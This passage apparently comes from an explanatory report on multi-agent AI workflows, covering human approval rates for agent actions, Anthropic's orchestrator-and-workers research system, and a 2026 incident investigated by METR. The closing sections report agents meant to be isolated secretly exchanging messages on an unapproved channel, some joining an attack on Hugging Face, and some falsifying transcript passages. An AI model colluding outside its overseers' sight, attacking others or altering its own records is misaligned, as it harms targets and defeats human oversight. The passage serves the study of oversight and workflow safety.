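Anthropic also examined about a million tool calls made by its customers' own systems. Claude estimated that a person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as tasks get longer, which may explain part of this difference. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

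About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared to take irreversible actions, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, though some may have been simulated. Anthropic could examine calls only one at a time, so the data don't show which calls belonged to the same workflow or how an error passed between agents.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also considers it impossible for people to approve each action in a long chain. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by risk and reversibility, with fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. A low interruption rate would be weak evidence of reliability, since it could equally mean that nobody was monitoring the agent.

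The February figures predate a change that made automatic checking the product's default. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constantly asking people to click "OK". He worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, also uses a model to review some actions. It reports that this reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats that use it have at least one interruption. That 7% can't be compared with Claude Code's 9%, because Cursor's software interrupts the user when a block needs a human decision, while the Claude Code figure counts users interrupting the agent.

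### An orchestrator with parallel workers

Developers' accounts can explain what went wrong inside a workflow, which surveys and usage statistics rarely do. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the system behind Claude's research feature. A lead agent plans the research and typically starts three to five workers at once, each with its own context and part of the question. The workers search the web and report back, and the lead agent decides whether to start more. Finally, a separate agent adds citations to the report.

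On Anthropic's internal test, this team outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. The post doesn't give the two scores, but the figure is presumably relative, so if the single agent scored 40%, the team would have scored about 76%. One task was to find the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched one company at a time and failed.

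The team also cost more to run. Single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how much the team gained from dividing the work.

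In early versions of the system, the lead agent sometimes started 50 workers for a simple question, and workers distracted one another with too many updates. When the lead agent told workers only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic reduced such problems by having the lead agent give each worker a goal, an output format, suitable tools and clear limits, and by adding rules for matching the number of workers to the difficulty of the question.

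Human testers found that the agents kept choosing web pages written to rank highly in search engines over more reliable sources, such as academic papers. This common-cause error was harder to see from inside the workflow. New instructions about source quality helped.

The lead agent also couldn't redirect workers once they had started, even if they were pursuing an unpromising line of research. It waited for the whole group to finish, so one slow search could hold up the entire system. Anthropic considered letting agents work without waiting for one another, but expected this to make it harder to combine results and keep errors from spreading.

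Two of its other remedies apply to most workflows. The first is to record full traces. When users complained that agents missed obvious information, the developers couldn't tell why until they did this. They also recommend that workers save long results as files and send the lead agent only a reference, so that details aren't lost in summaries.

As a case report, the post is good evidence that these faults occur and that the developers found the remedies useful. It doesn't report how often each fault occurred before and after the changes, and the company has an interest in presenting its product as a success. It does say that the design is a poor fit for tasks where agents depend heavily on one another, including most programming.

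The models in that account, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, are now old. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that agents were not yet good at coordinating with one another in real time. By February 2026, it described multi-agent systems that run autonomously for hours. An incident in July 2026 provided much stronger evidence that agents can coordinate, though their developer had intended them to work alone.

### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

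In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large cybersecurity test in which each agent was supposed to work separately. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved channel. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that the agents achieved things together that they couldn't have achieved alone.

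The workflow's actual topology differed from the planned one. The information graph, one of a workflow's three graphs, was meant to have no links between these agents. A channel shared by 1,200 agents can connect up to 719,400 pairs, although not every agent will have read every message. Any calculation based on the original design would have treated the agents' errors as independent and assumed that an error could not spread from one agent to another.

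A much smaller workflow could have the same problem. Suppose the invoice office runs three matchers separately and takes a vote, but all three can write to a shared notes folder. If one leaves a wrong conclusion there and the others read it, the votes are no longer independent, even though the office's diagram still shows three separate agents. Someone has to check what the agents read and wrote to find this out.

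Even the record of a run may not be fully reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified passages on a small scale. Developers who rely on traces therefore need to keep them where the agents can't change them.

This incident proves that isolation can fail, so a developer can't assume that agents are isolated just because the system was designed that way. But one case can't show how often isolation fails. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, yet dividing 1,200 by that number wouldn't give a useful failure rate, because the agents influenced one another and the incident is therefore statistically closer to one event than to 1,200. The conditions were also unusual, since few offices run thousands of agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible to solve as intended.

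The investigation had limits too. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the agents' activity. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

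A description of an incident also doesn't establish its cause. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants fuller investigations of such incidents to examine which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behavior, and whether the developer's planned fixes address its causes. METR expects this could take weeks or months. METR's own investigation didn't cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so other developers can't learn from it whether those fixes would keep agents apart.
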